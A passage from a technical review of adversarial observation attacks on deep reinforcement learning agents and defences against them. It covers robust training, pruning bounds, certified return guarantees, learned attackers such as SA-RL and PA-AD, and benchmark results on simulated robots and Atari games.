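training loss = ordinary loss + λ·E[ max_{ŝ∈B(s)} KL( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ) ]

The average runs over the states the agent visits in training, and λ is the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so if the divergence is 0.0002, the distance is at most 0.01.

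The penalty depends only on how much the action probabilities change, not on how much return the change loses. It discourages a swap between two equally good routes as strongly as a turn into a wall. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014), which studies learning without adversarial perturbations, weights each wrong action by its action gap. A similar weighting might direct the penalty towards changes that reduce return.

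Pedley and colleagues bound the policy's slope by multiplying one number for each layer, computed from the absolute values of that layer's weights. Their result about deleting weights follows because setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these numbers.

Pruning can increase a network's true slope even when it lowers the calculated bound. Suppose a network copies its input x into two units and outputs 5x − 5x. The true slope is 0 because the output is always 0, although the layer-by-layer calculation gives an upper bound of 10. Deleting the weight of −5 lowers the bound to about 7.1 but raises the true slope to 5. Pedley and colleagues state in their abstract that pruning never makes the policy less robust, but their theorem covers only the bound. They also note that the bound may rise again if training continues after pruning, because the remaining weights can grow.

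A smaller bound on the gap doesn't guarantee a higher return under attack either, because

attacked return = clean return − value gap

A policy that ignores its observations has a slope of 0 and no value gap, but it can still earn a low return. On the three-lane road, a car that starts in the middle lane and always steers left earns 1 instead of 4, with or without an attack. Pruning deletes weights from a network, and deleting all of them produces a constant policy, so Pedley and colleagues include the loss in clean performance in their bound. Relative to a chosen reference policy, the pruned agent's shortfall under attack is at most the sum of three terms: the original agent's clean shortfall, a limit on the return lost by pruning, and a limit on the damage from the attack. Pruning raises the second term and lowers the third. In tests on three simulated robots, they report that some intermediate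 levels of pruning improved robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the clean performance.

Sun and Zheng found trained agents that came close to the constant policy. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, an ordinary agent scored 34 without an attack and 0 under every attack they tried. An agent trained with WocaR, which adds an estimate of the worst-case return to the training objective, scored 31 without an attack. The strongest attack with a pixel limit of 3/255 reduced its score to 12, but with a limit of 15/255 the score was about 22, because the agent then moved forward whatever it saw.

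In a second task, an agent had to find gold and avoid a bomb. A WocaR agent averaged −63 without an attack and under each of three large attacks, so its value gap was practically zero. The ordinary agent averaged 157 without an attack and −53, 98 and −36 under the three attacks. The agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty averaged only 21 without an attack. Each average covers ten runs with widely varying scores, so small differences mean little. Sun and Zheng suspect that the methods failed here because a perturbed position is usually another valid position, where a different action may be correct.

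### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares standard training with training against the strongest attacker that could be found during learning, using four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. "Attacked" in the table is the lowest average return under six kinds of perturbation, though the true worst case could be lower. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the share of runs that would have to be attacked for the two agents to have the same average return.

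| Robot | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Robust, clean | Robust, attacked | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 44% |

Robust training raised every robot's return under attack but lowered its clean return by 32% to 72%. Attacks reduce the robust Ant's return by only 61, largely because its clean return is much lower than the standard Ant's. If attacks are rare, the standard agents get a higher return on average, although someone who must avoid even a single bad failure might still prefer the robust ones.

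Robust training can also fail against attacks unlike those the agent was trained to resist. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) tested simulated drones under falsified satellite positions. An agent trained with the best existing robust method completed about 20–24% of the missions, fewer than an agent without robust training. Their own method exposes a robust agent to gradually stronger perturbations while limiting drift in its value estimates. The resulting agent completed 99–100% of the missions.

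### Can the best policy also be robust?

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that performing well without an attacker need not conflict with performing well under attack. They assume that the action set is finite and that, for every state s, the optimal Q-function has the same highest-valued actions at s as at every observation in B(s), the set of observations the attacker is allowed to show. The optimal policy then behaves the same way under attack, so it has no value gap, and no other policy can earn more with or without the attacker.

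The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the result's usefulness depends on how often the assumption holds. It fails in every state of Zhang and colleagues' three-state example. Li, Zhang and colleagues reply that states where it fails are rare in complicated tasks. They prove that if the optimal Q-function is continuous almost everywhere, the assumption can fail only within ε of a state where the best actions tie or the Q-function is discontinuous.

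Their estimate that the exceptions take up a share of the state space of order ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions, is right if the ties are isolated points. Where a region in which left is best borders one in which right is best, the ties form a line or a surface, and the zone around it has a volume of order ε. In a room of one square metre with one straight border across it, a perturbation of up to 1 cm can change the decision on 2% of the floor, compared with roughly 0.01% under the ε^d estimate.

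Near a tie between actions, a perturbation of size ε can change an optimal agent's choice, but a wrong choice there loses at most 2Lε if the agent's Q-values have slope at most L. The loss can be much larger near a discontinuity such as the edge of a cliff, where two readings a centimetre apart can require different actions and the wrong one can lose all the remaining return. Such states may make up very little of the state space, but they still matter a great deal because an attacker can lead the agent to them.

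Li, Lv and colleagues accept the assumption and offer an explanation for why their robust agents nevertheless earned so much less. Under this assumption, standard and robust training have the same best policy, but both methods improve a policy in small steps and may stop at one that no small change improves. Their analysis suggests that a strong attacker during training creates many more of these stopping points, often at policies that are robust but earn little. They therefore adjust the attacker's strength during training and report that this consistently gave better results than training against the strongest attacker throughout.

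## Can a minimum return be guaranteed for a given trained agent?

A minimum return can be guaranteed for some trained agents if the attack is small enough. The bounds in the earlier sections hold for whole classes of agents, so they have to allow for the worst agent in the class. A certificate is a guarantee computed for one trained agent, so it can be much stronger. Some certificates show that attacks up to a given size can't change the agent's actions. Others limit how far such attacks can lower the agent's average return when random noise is added to its observations.

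### Checking whether an action can change

Suppose we compute the range of each of a greedy agent's Q-value estimates over all observations within ε. If the lowest value for the preferred action is above the highest value for every other action, no false observation within ε can change the agent's choice.

Suppose a network takes a position x and computes h = max(0, 2x − 1). Its estimate is 3h for steering left and 2h + 0.5 for steering right. The true position is 1, and the attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.1 in either direction, so h lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The estimate for left lies between 2.4 and 3.6, and the estimate for right between 2.1 and 2.9. These ranges overlap, so the check fails. But the estimate for left exceeds the estimate for right by h − 0.5, which is at least 0.3, so the agent steers left whatever the attacker does. A failed check therefore doesn't prove that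 an attack exists. Large networks have many layers, and the computed ranges tend to get looser with each one.

CARRL, the agent in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019), uses these ranges to choose the action whose estimate has the highest guaranteed minimum. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps, random noise lowered an ordinary agent's return from 199 to 141, while CARRL earned 180 under the same noise. CARRL doesn't guarantee these measured returns.

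The ranges describe the network's estimates, which may be wrong. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) therefore widens each range by a margin α at both ends to cover the optimal Q-values. The lower end of the widened range is still not a minimum return under a continuing attack, because an optimal Q-value assumes that the agent acts perfectly from the next step on. On the ledge road, "forward" has a Q-value of 9 at step 1, but the car's return is only 1 if an attacker makes it fall at step 2.

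### From certified steps to a certified return

In a deterministic environment, certifying the agent's action at every state on a clean run does certify the return from that starting state. The attacked agent begins in the same state and takes the same action, so it reaches the same next state, and this repeats until the episode ends.

In a random environment, the next run may visit unchecked states, but a statistical guarantee is still possible. If 300 independent clean runs contain no state that fails the check, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all clean runs contain a failing state. An attacked agent can depart from its clean run only in a failing state, so if returns lie between 0 and M, the value gap is at most 1% of M, with the same 95% confidence.

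A single uncertified state can invalidate the guarantee. If 99 of the 100 states on the ditch road pass the check but the first one fails, the attacker may be able to put the car in the ditch immediately, making the return 0. The certificates for the other 99 states are still correct, but the car then never reaches those states.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, deal with this by searching through the runs that an attack could cause. Their agent first averages its Q-value estimates over many noisy copies of the observation, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Averaging limits how quickly the estimates can change. If they always lie between V_min and V_max, and the two highest averages are q₁ and q₂, the action can't change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

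r = (σ/2)·[ Φ⁻¹( (q₁ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min) ) − Φ⁻¹( (q₂ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min) ) ]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.1, estimates between 0 and 10, and averages of 8, 5 and 2 for three actions, r is 0.042. Using the third average instead of the second gives 0.084, so the attacker needs a perturbation at least that large to make the agent take the worst action. A larger σ makes the averages smoother but also tends to bring them closer together, so the best σ depends on the game. Wu and colleagues estimate V_min and V_max from a sample of states and clip the network's outputs to that range. They also estimate the averages by sampling, so each radius holds only with a chosen confidence.

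The search uses a simulator to follow every action that a perturbation of size up to ε might cause, starting from the first state. The lowest return among the resulting runs is a guaranteed minimum. Suppose that on the ten-step ledge road, a perturbation of 0.02 might make the car turn onto the ledge at step 0, one of 0.03 might make it fall from the ledge, and no perturbation below 0.05 can change any other action on the wide road. For ε = 0.025, the search finds the clean run and a run along the ledge, and both earn 10. For ε = 0.04, it also finds the run in which the car turns and then falls, so the guaranteed minimum drops to 1. Checking only the states on the clean run would reveal the possible turn, which is harmless by itself, but would miss the fall.

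The method requires a deterministic environment, and the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If two actions are possible at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible runs. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by pruning branches and storing results already computed.

They applied their certificates to agents from nine training methods. In Freeway, the guaranteed minimum often equalled the return they measured under an attack, so no higher guarantee is possible in those cases. In Pong, the search gave a minimum above zero only for weak attacks and little noise. RadialRL, which trains against an upper bound on the loss under perturbation, produced the most robust agents in Freeway, while one version of Zhang and colleagues' penalty did so in Pong.

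### Adding noise and certifying the whole episode

Policy smoothing, the defence Kumar and colleagues proposed, certifies the return directly, even if the attack changes the agent's actions. At each step, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in its observation before acting. The attacker has a total budget B for the episode, so the squared sizes of all perturbations add up to at most B². It can adapt each perturbation to everything that has happened so far, including the earlier noise, but it can't know the noise the agent is about to add.

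Take any event, such as "the agent scores at least 50", that has probability p without an attack. Kumar and colleagues prove that under every such attack its probability is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

If there were only one observation, this would follow from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the event that a shift of a Gaussian distribution makes least likely. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the size of the shift matters. Fixed shifts of 3 and 4 at two steps would have the same effect on the worst-case event as a single shift of 5.

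An adaptive attacker complicates this because its second shift can depend on the first noisy observation, so the combined distribution is no longer a shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues show that random choices don't help the attacker, since some deterministic choice is always at least as harmful. They then work backwards from the last step. Holding everything before the last two shifts fixed, they merge those shifts into one without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this leaves one shift of size B in the first observation.

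To get from probabilities to returns, suppose the return lies between 0 and M. Its average is the area under the curve that gives, for each x, the probability of a return above x:

E[return] = ∫₀^M P(return > x) dx

An attack lowers a probability p by at most p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). This drop is largest when Φ⁻¹(p) = B/(2σ), where it equals Φ(B/2σ) − Φ(−B/2σ). Therefore

value gap ≤ M·( 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1 )

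For B = σ, the agent can lose at most 38.3% of M. It can lose exactly that much in a one-decision game where it earns M if the noisy reading is below a threshold and nothing otherwise. If it earns M 69.1% of the time without an attack, an attack that raises the reading by σ lowers this to 30.9%.

The guarantee is higher for an agent that succeeds more often. With B = σ, an agent that wins 99% of its games still wins at least 90.8% under attack, and one that wins 90% wins at least 61.1%.

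The horizon H doesn't appear in the bound, but this is useful only if the total budget stays fixed. An attacker who may use 0.1σ at every step has a total budget of 0.1σ·√H:

| Steps | Total budget at 0.1σ per step | Largest loss | Largest loss with a fixed total of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5σ | 19.7% of M | 38.3% of M |
| 100 | σ | 38.3% of M | 38.3% of M |
| 400 | 2σ | 68.3% of M | 38.3% of M |
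| 2,500 | 5σ | 98.8% of M | 38.3% of M |

M may also grow with the horizon. If the agent can receive a reward of up to 1 per step, 38.3% of M is 38.3 for 100 steps and 957 for 2,500.

For rewards of this kind, the bound improves if it is applied to each step separately, because an attack can't affect a reward the agent has already received. The reward at step t depends on at most t + 1 false observations, with a total budget of 0.1σ·√(t+1). Adding up the largest possible loss at each of the 100 steps gives 26.1. The bounds from the section on attacks at every step are much weaker here. A shift of 0.1σ changes the noisy agent's action probabilities by at most 0.04. For a change of that size, δH(H+1)/2 is 201, and the better bound from the second proof is 76.3.

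Wu and colleagues also smooth whole episodes, with a per-step limit of ε. Their bound on the average return allows a loss of √(2/π)·M·ε√H/σ, which is 79.8% of M when ε√H = σ. They attribute its looseness to poor estimates of the range of returns, but the constant is also twice as large as necessary. Their bound on percentiles is tighter. When ε√H = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 15.9th percentile of returns without an attack.

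### The price of the noise

The certificate applies to the noisy agent, which may earn less than the original even without an attack. If noise lowers an agent's average return from 200 to 150 and an attack can lower it by at most another 40, the guaranteed average return is 110, which is 90 below what the original agent earns without an attack.

When observations are large, the noise is far bigger than the attack it protects against. An image of 84 × 84 pixels contains 7,056 numbers, so noise of σ per pixel has a typical total size of 84σ in every frame, while the attack budget is σ for the whole episode. Huang and colleagues' change of 0.001 per pixel has a size of 0.084 in one frame and 0.84 over 100 frames. To limit the loss from this change to 38.3%, the agent would need noise of 0.84 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which would hide most of the picture. How much noise an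 agent can tolerate depends on the game. Wu and colleagues tested Freeway agents with σ up to 1, but recommend between 0.01 and 0.03 for Pong.

Kumar and colleagues estimated each guaranteed return from 10,000 episodes, with 95% confidence. For a game with many possible scores, they must estimate the probability of exceeding each score, with a sampling error of up to 1.4 percentage points. They therefore treat an observed 90% as 88.6%, which lowers the guaranteed probability at B = σ from 61.1% to 58.2%. Sampling also limits how large a budget they can certify. Even if an agent wins all 10,000 games, they can conclude only that it wins at least 99.97% of the time, and the guaranteed win rate falls to 50% at a budget of 3.4σ.

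The experiments covered CartPole, Mountain Car, Freeway, and a version of Pong that ends after one goal, typically about 100 steps. In CartPole and one-goal Pong, the guaranteed average return for some perturbation budgets was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under an actual attack. For a full game of Pong, which takes 21 goals to win, the guarantees were no longer useful.

Kumar and colleagues attribute this failure to the certificate having to cover the worst case, in which one false observation affects all later rewards. In Pong, however, play largely restarts after each goal. Suppose a game has 20 independent rounds worth 1 each, and the attacker spreads a budget of σ evenly over them. The attacker then has 0.22σ per round and can reduce the return from each by at most 8.9%, or 1.8 in total, while the general bound allows a loss of 7.7. A certificate that accounted for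 the separate rounds could be much stronger.

### Certificates as an optimisation problem

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) calculates the minimum return in another way. An attack makes some episodes more likely and others less likely. Let p be the distribution of the noisy agent's episodes without an attack and q the distribution under attack. The aim is to find the lowest average return over the set of all q that allowed attacks can produce, but this set is hard to search. Mu and colleagues therefore search a larger, convex set, which contains every distribution whose divergence from p is at most some limit ρ. Since the larger set includes every q that an allowed attack can produce, its minimum can't be higher than the true one, so it is a valid guarantee.

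They measure divergence as the average of f(q/p) under p, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(x) = ½|x − 1| gives the total variation distance. Writing J for the return of an episode, they convert the search over distributions into the dual problem

max over ν > 0 and η of ν·( η − E_p[ f*(η + ρ − J/ν) ] )

where f*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over positive x. The original problem has an unknown for every possible episode, whereas the dual has only two. Any pair of values for ν and η gives a valid lower bound, so a poor choice makes the certificate weaker but not wrong.

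This is why Mu and colleagues can choose ν and η using 1,000 episodes and then estimate the average with 10,000 new ones. They subtract an allowance for sampling error, which they calculate with Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence. The allowance is 3.3 for a quantity that ranges from 0 to 200.

With total variation, the worst q moves probability ρ from the best episodes to the worst possible one. Suppose a noisy agent earns 200 in 80% of episodes and 100 in nearly all the others, but very rarely earns 0. For B = σ, ρ is 0.383, so the guaranteed average is 180 − 0.383 × 200 = 103. Kumar and colleagues' formula guarantees 144 because it accounts for how hard it is for a Gaussian shift to make a very rare failure common. The calculation must use the lowest return that can occur, not the lowest in the sample. If the agent crashes once in 100,000 episodes, a sample of 10,000 will contain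 no crash about 90% of the time.

For budgets measured like Kumar and colleagues' B, Mu and colleagues use a different divergence with an adjustable parameter, and report higher guarantees than Kumar and colleagues, especially in Freeway. They argue that their method is always at least as good, but with unlimited samples it can't be better. For any distribution of returns, there is a one-step game in which a shift of B lowers the average return to exactly the value Kumar and colleagues guarantee, so a higher guarantee based on the same information would be false for that game. The improvement probably comes from how the two methods handle a finite sample.

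### Does it matter when the attacker strikes?

To calculate ρ, Mu and colleagues assume that the attacker uses the whole budget on the first observation. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) makes the same assumption, because an early perturbation affects everything that follows.

This argument isn't enough. On the three-lane road, a car that starts in the middle crashes only after two false observations in a row, so an attacker limited to the first one can't make it crash. Kumar and colleagues also warn that the attacker with a single shift isn't necessarily the strongest in a particular environment.

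Their theorem nevertheless justifies the calculated certificates. It limits the change in the probability of any event to 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1, for attackers who perturb observations at any number of steps and adapt as they go. The largest change in the probability of any event is the total variation distance between the clean and attacked episodes. The set that Mu and colleagues search therefore contains every adaptive attack with total budget B, and a similar argument covers their other divergence. The assumption is unnecessary for these budgets and also when the attacker's limit is the sum of the absolute changes, because the square root of the sum of squares can't exceed that sum.

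Li, Panda and Xiang state their framework more generally, for limits on the sum of p-th powers with any finite p of at least 1. For p above 2, the assumption can give a false guarantee. Take p = 4 and 100 observations of one number each. An attacker who may shift one observation by σ can instead shift all 100 by 0.316σ, since both attacks have the same sum of fourth powers. The second attack has a total size of 3.16σ in Kumar and colleagues' measure. If the final reward depends on the sum of the noisy readings, this attack can reduce the return by 88.6% of M, but the certificate for a single shift gives a maximum reduction of only 38.3% of M. The experiments of Li, Panda and Xiang use p = 1 and p = 2, so this problem doesn't affect them.

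They also proved the formula ρ = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 for p = 1, where ε is the total budget. Mu and colleagues print it as 2Φ(ε/2σ² − 1), which is probably a misprint because it would give a distance of 0.317 instead of 0 for an attack of size zero.

### Guarantees for cautious users

A high average can hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang therefore certify a measure that gives more weight to bad episodes:

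(1/β)·log E[ exp(β·J) ], with β < 0

If an agent earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, its average return is 5, but this measure is 2.8 for β = −0.2. The search for the worst distribution works as before, with exp(β·J) in place of the return.

They tested agents in CartPole and in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad, with total budgets from 0 to 1. They publish the certified returns as curves, but the noise levels already show how strong a guarantee one can expect. The table gives the largest share of M that the general bound allows an attack to remove:

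| Total budget | Lunar Lander, σ = 0.05 | CartPole, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38.3% | 9.9% |
| 0.1 | 68.3% | 19.7% |
| 0.2 | 95.4% | 38.3% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 78.9% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 98.8% |

For most of the budgets tested in Lunar Lander, the certificate therefore guarantees little more than the worst return the agent can get.

Li, Panda and Xiang also varied β during training. Cautious training generally raised the certified returns, even when the certificate was for the ordinary average. It helped most at large budgets, which makes sense because the certificates there depend almost entirely on the worst episodes, which cautious training is meant to prevent. But too much caution lowered the guarantee. In Lunar Lander, certified averages rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, and fell at −0.8.

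A simpler task shows why. An agent observes how worn a machine is and decides whether to repair it. A repair costs 2, or 5 if the machine has reached the last stage of wear. The best policy is to repair once the wear passes a threshold, and cautious training lowers this threshold. A falsely low reading is then less likely to delay a repair until the last stage. If the threshold is too low, however, the agent pays for many unnecessary repairs, even without an attack.

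## How much return do trained agents lose in tests?

In the best-known tests, attacks at every step cut the return of most agents not trained to resist them by more than three quarters. Agents with such training usually lost less, but stronger attacks have repeatedly lowered their return too.

A measured loss is a lower estimate of the worst-case value gap. If an attack lowers an agent's average return from 100 to 40, the worst-case gap is at least 60, apart from sampling error. A theorem or certificate gives an upper limit. If a certificate guarantees this agent a return of at least 30, the gap is between 60 and 70. A failed attack gives little information about the gap, because a measured loss of 0 is compatible with any gap up to the upper limit.

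### Ten environments in 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested agents in six simulated robot tasks and four Atari games, running 50 episodes for each result. The limit ε applied to every number in the observation at every step. For the robots, "attacked" in the table is the lowest average return under five attacks. For the games, it is the return under PGD, which searches for a harmful image in ten small steps. The "penalty" agents trained with the penalty on policy changes, using a gradient search for the worst false observation. DDPG is a training algorithm for continuous actions.

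| Environment and algorithm | ε | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Ant, DDPG | 0.2 | 1,487 | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 |
| Inverted Pendulum, DDPG | 0.3 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 423 |
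| Reacher, DDPG | 1.5 | −4.4 | −27.9 | −5.4 | −12.1 |
| Pong, DQN | 1/255 | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway, DQN | 1/255 | 34 | 0 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| BankHeist, DQN | 1/255 | 1,308 | 56 | 1,245 | 1,006 |

In RoadRunner, the tenth environment, the penalty agent's score fell from 34,032 to 20,402 under attack. The score of an agent trained with attacks on half of its frames fell from 22,944 to 14. A Hopper agent attacked throughout training earned 6.1 without an attack and 3.6 with one. Its value gap was tiny because it had hardly learned to move.

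The loss in return depended heavily on the attack. Random noise lowered the ordinary Walker2d agent's return from 4,620 to 4,480. An attack called MAD, which looks for the false observation that changes the agent's action distribution most, lowered it to 4,469. The "robust Sarsa" attack, or RS, lowered it to 914. RS first learns a Q-function from runs of the trained agent, then looks for false observations that lead to actions with low Q-values. Tests with only noise and MAD would have shown a loss of about 150 instead of 3,706.

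Unlike MAD, which doesn't account for lost return, RS searches for actions that reduce return. Zhang and colleagues train the Q-function in RS to give similar actions similar values, because an estimate that varied sharply between similar actions would misdirect the search.

### Attackers that learn

RS and MAD choose each false observation without planning for later ones. In 2021, Huan Zhang and others published a follow-up method, SA-RL, that uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that plans ahead.

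For a video game, this attacker has to output a whole image at every step, which is hard to learn. Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, splits the job in two. A "director" learns which way to push the victim's action probabilities, or which action to induce if the victim is deterministic. An "actor" then searches for an allowed false observation that has this effect.

The next table gives their results for ordinary agents, averaged over 1,000 episodes for the games and 50 for the robots. "Best untrained attack" is the lowest return under any attack that doesn't train an attacker with reinforcement learning.

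| Environment and algorithm | ε | Clean | Best untrained attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway, DQN | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.075 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.15 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
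| Ant, PPO | 0.15 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The Hopper agent is apparently the one tested in 2020, since its clean average and standard deviation are the same. Its measured loss of return was 2,434 in 2020, 2,531 under SA-RL and 3,007 under PA-AD. In Pong, PA-AD produced the lowest possible score with about a twentieth of the pixel change that Zhang and colleagues allowed.

Sun and colleagues prove that PA-AD produces a worst-case attacker if its director is optimal, and SA-RL has a similar guarantee, but neither guarantee ensures that training finds the best attacker. SA-RL left the Pong agent with 20 points, although much simpler attacks took the score below zero. On HalfCheetah, PA-AD reduced return less than SA-RL did, so the PA-AD attacker can't have been the worst case there.

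Learned attackers also lowered the scores of agents that had resisted simpler attacks. The table below includes ATLA agents, which trained in alternation with an SA-RL attacker, and PA-ATLA agents, which trained in alternation with a PA-AD attacker. The perturbation limits were 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for Ant, and the tests again used 50 episodes.

| Robot and training | Clean | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
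|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, penalty | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d, ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| Ant, penalty | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant, PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Testing with RS alone would understate how much return the Ant agent trained with the penalty can lose. It loses only a fifth of its return under RS, but its return falls below zero under PA-AD.

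An attack's strength depends on its settings as well as its design, so attacks with the same name can differ in strength, and a high score under one is weak evidence of robustness. The penalty Walker2d agent also seems to come from the 2020 tests, but RS lowered its return to 2,168 there, compared with 3,808 here.

Sun and colleagues rank the robust agents by average return across five attacks, but ranking them by worst-case return can give a different order. On Walker2d, the penalty agent has a slightly higher average than the ATLA agent (3,259 against 3,178) but a lower minimum (1,042 against 1,224). Adding more weak attacks to the test would also raise an agent's average without making the agent safer.

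Training against one learned attacker also doesn't guarantee resistance to another. The PA-ATLA Hopper agent's return fell from 3,449 without an attack to 2,521 under PA-AD and to 1,529 under SA-RL.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Li, Lv and colleagues compared several kinds of robust training under six attacks, including RS, SA-RL and PA-AD. They trained 17 agents with each method, averaged returns over 50 episodes, and reported the median performance. Their own method, BARPO, combines ordinary training with training against an attacker who changes the agent's action distribution as much as possible instead of one who minimises the return. RADIAL is the RadialRL method from the previous section. Each entry gives the clean return followed by the lowest attacked return.

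| Robot | ε | Penalty | RADIAL | WocaR | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,518 → 1,286 | 3,254 → 993 | 3,629 → 1,171 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,875 → 997 | 2,531 → 426 | 4,226 → 1,064 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 4,739 → 1,327 | 4,723 → 2,270 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,367 → 2,355 | 4,358 → 2,364 | 4,069 → 1,830 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

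BARPO has the highest return under attack on every robot, although its lead of 54 on Hopper is small enough to be due to chance. It still loses 34% to 64% of its clean return. The comparison doesn't include PA-ATLA, whose lowest returns in Sun and colleagues' tests were higher than BARPO's on three of the four robots. Sun and colleagues used separately trained attackers and may have selected agents differently, so their results don't show which method is better.

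No attack was the strongest in every case. The ordinary Hopper agent earned a return of 823 under PA-AD but only 79 under SA-RL, whereas Sun and colleagues found PA-AD to be the stronger of the two. For the BARPO Hopper agent, RS reduced return more than either learned attacker did. A sound test should therefore use several attacks and report the lowest return.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested two simulated four-legged robots in episodes of up to 400 steps, or four seconds. Their attacker, STAR, learns which parts of the observation to alter most, and it concentrated on the body's orientation and the front legs. Over 20 episodes, an attack with ε = 0.025 lowered the average reward per step of one robot, Aliengo, from 0.941 to 0.622, a drop of 34%. With ε = 0.1, the other robot, ANYmal, dropped 37%,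 from 1.141 to 0.714. The paper reports ANYmal's drop as 45% because it divides by Aliengo's clean reward instead of ANYmal's.

Average reward per step can leave out much of the value gap because it doesn't count the reward lost when an episode ends early. Under attack, the ANYmal robot fell on 0.746% of steps. If each fall ended the episode, as the set-up describes, attacked episodes lasted at most 134 steps on average. Total return would then be at most about 96, compared with at least 410 without an attack, a loss of more than three quarters.

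If an attacker makes the task impossible during training, the agent has nothing to learn from. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) address this in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* by adjusting the attack's strength in each state so that an agent adapted to the attack could still recover a chosen share α of the gap between the worst-case and clean values. With a clean value of 10, a worst-case value of 2 and α = 0.6, the adapted agent must still be able to achieve at least 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8.

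The experiments used HalfCheetah, with three training seeds and 20 episodes per evaluation, and the returns were published as curves. Agents trained with α = 0.6 did best over the whole range of attack strengths. Agents trained against one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength, so a test at a single ε can favour the agent trained at that ε. The test attack followed the gradient of a learned Q-function and did not plan ahead, so a learned attacker might cause larger losses.

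Schott and colleagues' limits on ε also can't be compared directly with those in the earlier HalfCheetah tests, because they limit the square root of the summed squared changes, while the earlier tests limit the change to each number separately. A limit of 0.15 on each of the 17 numbers in a HalfCheetah observation allows a combined change of up to 0.62.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026) is a benchmark that runs the same attacks and defences on different agents. It covers LunarLander and a highway-driving task, with agents trained by DQN, PPO and SAC (another method for continuous actions). It uses five values of ε from 0 to 0.05, with 120 episodes at each. The score is the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the area for the clean agent, so 1 means no loss.

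In LunarLander, the SAC agent scored 0.590 under PGD, and the DQN agent scored 0.793 under the single-step attack FGSM. These scores don't show how much return the agents lost at a given ε. If the area is calculated by joining the five points with straight lines, the largest ε has a weight of 25%. A score of 0.590 could then mean a 43% loss at every positive ε, or no loss except at the largest ε, where the return would be far below zero.

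PGD reduced the DQN agent's return less than FGSM did, although it searches more thoroughly. Its step size may be the reason. PGD takes ten steps of ε/10, so it reaches the limit ε only if its direction never reverses, while FGSM uses all of ε in one step. Both attacks are also designed to increase a measure of the policy's error, rather than to reduce return directly.

The highway agents scored between 0.969 and 1.004 without a defence, which Mohan and colleagues interpret as robustness. But none of their attackers learned from the environment, so the worst-case gap could be larger. The highway PPO agent scored 1.000 under every attack and defence, so it probably chose the same actions whatever it observed, like the Freeway agent that always moved forward.

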